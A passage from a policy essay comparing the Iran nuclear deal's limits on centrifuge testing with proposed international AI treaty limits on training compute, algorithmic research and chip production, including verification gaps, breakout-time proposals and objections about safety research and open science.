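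Finke's plan would make it easy for a reluctant country to end the agreement. If the parties agreed on neither the conditions nor an extension, the limits would lapse, so a government that wanted to resume development would only have to withhold its consent. UN Resolution 2231 had the same default. Finke suggests a smaller group of parties could decide instead, but this would make the agreement less attractive to the countries left out.

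### The rules side by side

| Centrifuge rule | Nearest AI proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted models | The draft treaty's list of approved training techniques | Applies only to runs above 10²² operations |
| Limit on the scale of tests | Maximum of 10²⁴ operations per training run | No limit on the number of small experiments |
| Larger tests allowed on set dates | None. Finke would raise the compute limit in steps | Each step depends on conditions, not on a date |
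| Approval before building a prototype | Inspectors' approval before a run above 10²² operations; registration of research plans, described by Scher | Smaller runs need no approval, and registration covers only high-risk organisations and researchers |
| No accumulation of enriched uranium from research | None | Developers could keep the models they train in permitted runs |
| Limits on manufacturing | Monitoring of chip factories, with optional yearly limits on production | Algorithms need no factory |
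| Agreed measure of performance | Operations for training runs and H100-equivalents for chips; capability tests of new models | No formula connects the test results to the limits |

The proposed AI limits have no schedule for increases, but this matters less than it seems. Iran's test groups could grow only when the R&D plan allowed it, whereas a fixed limit on computing operations becomes looser in effect as methods improve, because the same number of operations achieves more. Scheduled increases would loosen it further.

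A ban on accumulating models would not help much either. Developers could delete each test model after measuring it, much as Iran remixed its uranium streams, but they would keep the method, which is usually more valuable than the model.

The lack of a performance formula is a bigger gap. For the IR-2m and IR-4, a higher measured output would have reduced the number of machines Iran could install. Article XIII of the draft treaty has the same aim. It lets the technical body test newly trained models and propose lower thresholds if the models have become more capable. But the body would have to judge how far to lower the thresholds, and either the United States or China could veto the change. Pachocki's perplexity proposal would provide an agreed but incomplete numerical measure.

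The draft's optional limits on chip production are close to those in Annex I of the Iran deal, which tied centrifuge production to Iran's needs. The draft would let countries replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but not build a stockpile that would shorten the time to superintelligence after a withdrawal. Countries would have the same argument about how many spares they need.

### Counting prototypes and finding algorithms

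Iran had to build an IR-8 to test one, and inspectors could count the centrifuges it built, whereas testing a new AI training method takes only code and some time on ordinary AI chips. In Barnett's survey, about half of the innovations behind two leading models could have been developed on eight H100s. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, because few individuals own more than that and inspectors would struggle to find smaller clusters.

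By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that speed, the same chips could rerun the experiments behind the transformer in about 42 minutes. Such work would also be easy to hide inside a large, declared data centre, where eight chips might make up less than a ten-thousandth of the total.

A successful algorithm also spreads much faster than a successful centrifuge. Iran was running small cascades of IR-6s in 2013, but it still needed factories, materials and years of work to fill its plants with them. Anyone with a copy of a better algorithm can use it at once on the chips they already have. This makes algorithmic research more like simulating centrifuges on a computer, which the Iran deal left unrestricted, than like testing cascades.

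Supporters of research limits reply that small experiments are not enough. Scher cites industry researchers who report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at larger scale. Testing them at that scale takes more chips, which are easier to detect. If inspectors reviewed the code of every large training run, they could catch a new method even if they had missed the experiments that produced it. Such a review would work somewhat like the deal's ban on full test cascades.

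That defence fails if the cheat also has a large secret cluster. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure whether a site with 1,000 would be found, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and 100 could do it in about four months.

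Another reply is that few people can do this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. Inspectors could interview many of them and track where they work. A large secret project would have to recruit from this group, and any member might report it. But large research programmes can be kept secret. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme for about two decades after signing the 1972 convention against such weapons, and tens of thousands of people worked on it. That convention had no inspections, so the case doesn't show that verification would fail.

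The law itself would deter most researchers and investors. Scher guesses that worldwide effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, gains would fall from sixfold a year to about 20 percent a year or less, and a compute cap would last at least ten times as long. A ban would therefore be valuable even if some people broke it. However, this calculation assumes that AI systems do not replace the researchers who stop.

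Research on chips is much closer to the centrifuge case. A new chip is a physical object, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Manufacturers see the designs they work from, and independent laboratories can take finished chips apart to assess their performance. Scher also proposes working with the few companies that sell chip-design software, which would give inspectors some view of the stage before a prototype and had no equivalent in the Iran deal.

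But chip research matters less for a cap on operations than research on algorithms, which inspectors would find hardest to monitor.

### What writers on AI take from the Iran deal

Writers who use the deal as a model for AI have mostly borrowed its breakout time and inspections, and paid little attention to its testing rules. Scher and colleagues cite the Iranian case, including the UN sanctions, the Stuxnet attack and the bombing of June 2025, as a precedent for enforcement.

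A September 2026 proposal for an AI pause would replace a fixed cap with an "AI breakout time". Governments would set the permitted level of AI so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from that level would need at least two to three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities, such as fully automated AI research or the ability to engineer a deadly virus. The target is longer than the Iran deal's one year because the estimates are much less certain, and an estimated three years might turn out to be one.

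Governments could lengthen this breakout time by lowering the permitted level of AI or reducing the number of chips, just as the Iran deal combined limits on centrifuges and uranium. If someone leaked a more efficient algorithm, the permitted level would fall, and companies might have to destroy their most capable models.

This would deal with erosion better than a fixed cap if someone could calculate the breakout time. For Iran, analysts could start from the known stock of uranium and the measured capacity of the centrifuges. There is no accepted formula for AI. Published rates of algorithmic progress vary so widely that two experts could reach very different answers from the same chips and models. A country that opposed a reduction could choose an estimate that made it unnecessary.

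The proposal also contrasts AI, which speeds up its own development, with uranium, where each kilogram takes the same work to enrich. This overstates the difference, because the last steps of enrichment are also the quickest. The Iran deal therefore limited even low-enriched uranium, and the same reasoning supports setting an AI limit well below the dangerous level.

AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew a more cautious lesson in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, which he wrote during the bombing of Iran. He supports an international inspectorate for AI, and thinks chips are easier to track than nuclear technology because so few companies can make them. But inspectors can establish facts without settling what governments should do about them, and the war happened even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran.

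Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment far more easily than they could tell whether the country had decided to build a weapon. In AI, they might track the ten largest data centres but not the top thousand, or miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing its research. Brundage adds that some dangerous changes in AI might take only hours or minutes, although nobody knows yet. If so, a breakout time of two to three years would be impossible for those changes, and inspectors would need automated monitoring to notice them.

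*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on the nuclear comparison. The works often criticize the idea of an "IAEA for AI" because software is intangible, changes quickly and comes mostly from private companies. Several respond by focusing on chips. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful for showing which nuclear rules would not work for AI. The limits on test cascades are one example, since they depended on machines that inspectors could count.

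### Objections to restricting research

One objection is that a ban would hold back safety research, which often uses the same methods as capabilities research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and then helped make chatbots commercially successful. Under Article VIII, officials would have to decide whether to allow the next method of this kind before anyone knew whether it would mainly advance safety or capabilities. The draft lets the technical body exempt training runs for safety evaluations, but that would not settle whether new methods are allowed.

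A ban could also make its own exit conditions impossible to meet. Some of the conditions Finke discusses require a model above a set level of capability that testers cannot trick into producing harmful output, or whose output researchers can fully explain. If the limits prohibited models that capable, nobody could build the one needed to lift the limits. Slower safety research might also weaken the agreement, since verified safety work prolongs cooperation in Gan's model.

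The proposed limits would also restrict open science. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations and researchers submit their results for review before publication, and acknowledges that researchers in sensitive fields would have to change how they use public code repositories. Scher and colleagues point to American nuclear law, which treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but note that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

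Encryption is a less encouraging precedent. The United States long controlled the export of encryption software as a munition. But a federal court in California ruled in 1996 that source code is protected speech, and the government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. AI algorithms resemble encryption software more than bomb designs, because they have many ordinary uses and spread as easily as text.

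Two of the works that Hatz reviews describe problems with secrecy. Toby Ord recalls that Soviet spies obtained secrets from the wartime American bomb project despite its heavy security. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage both decision-making and the trust that cooperation requires. Governments could also misuse the monitoring. Scher warns that, without safeguards, some of the 28 mechanisms could serve political repression or suppress legitimate research.

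Scher and colleagues accept much of this and call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They defend it mainly by arguing that the alternative would be more intrusive, since inspectors might eventually have to monitor home computers.

A short agreement would not avoid this problem. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use, a run too small to need monitoring could match what a run of 10²⁴ operations achieves today before Finke's five years ended. Progress might slow under a cap, but unless it slowed a lot, even a five-year agreement would need either limits on research or much lower monitoring thresholds.
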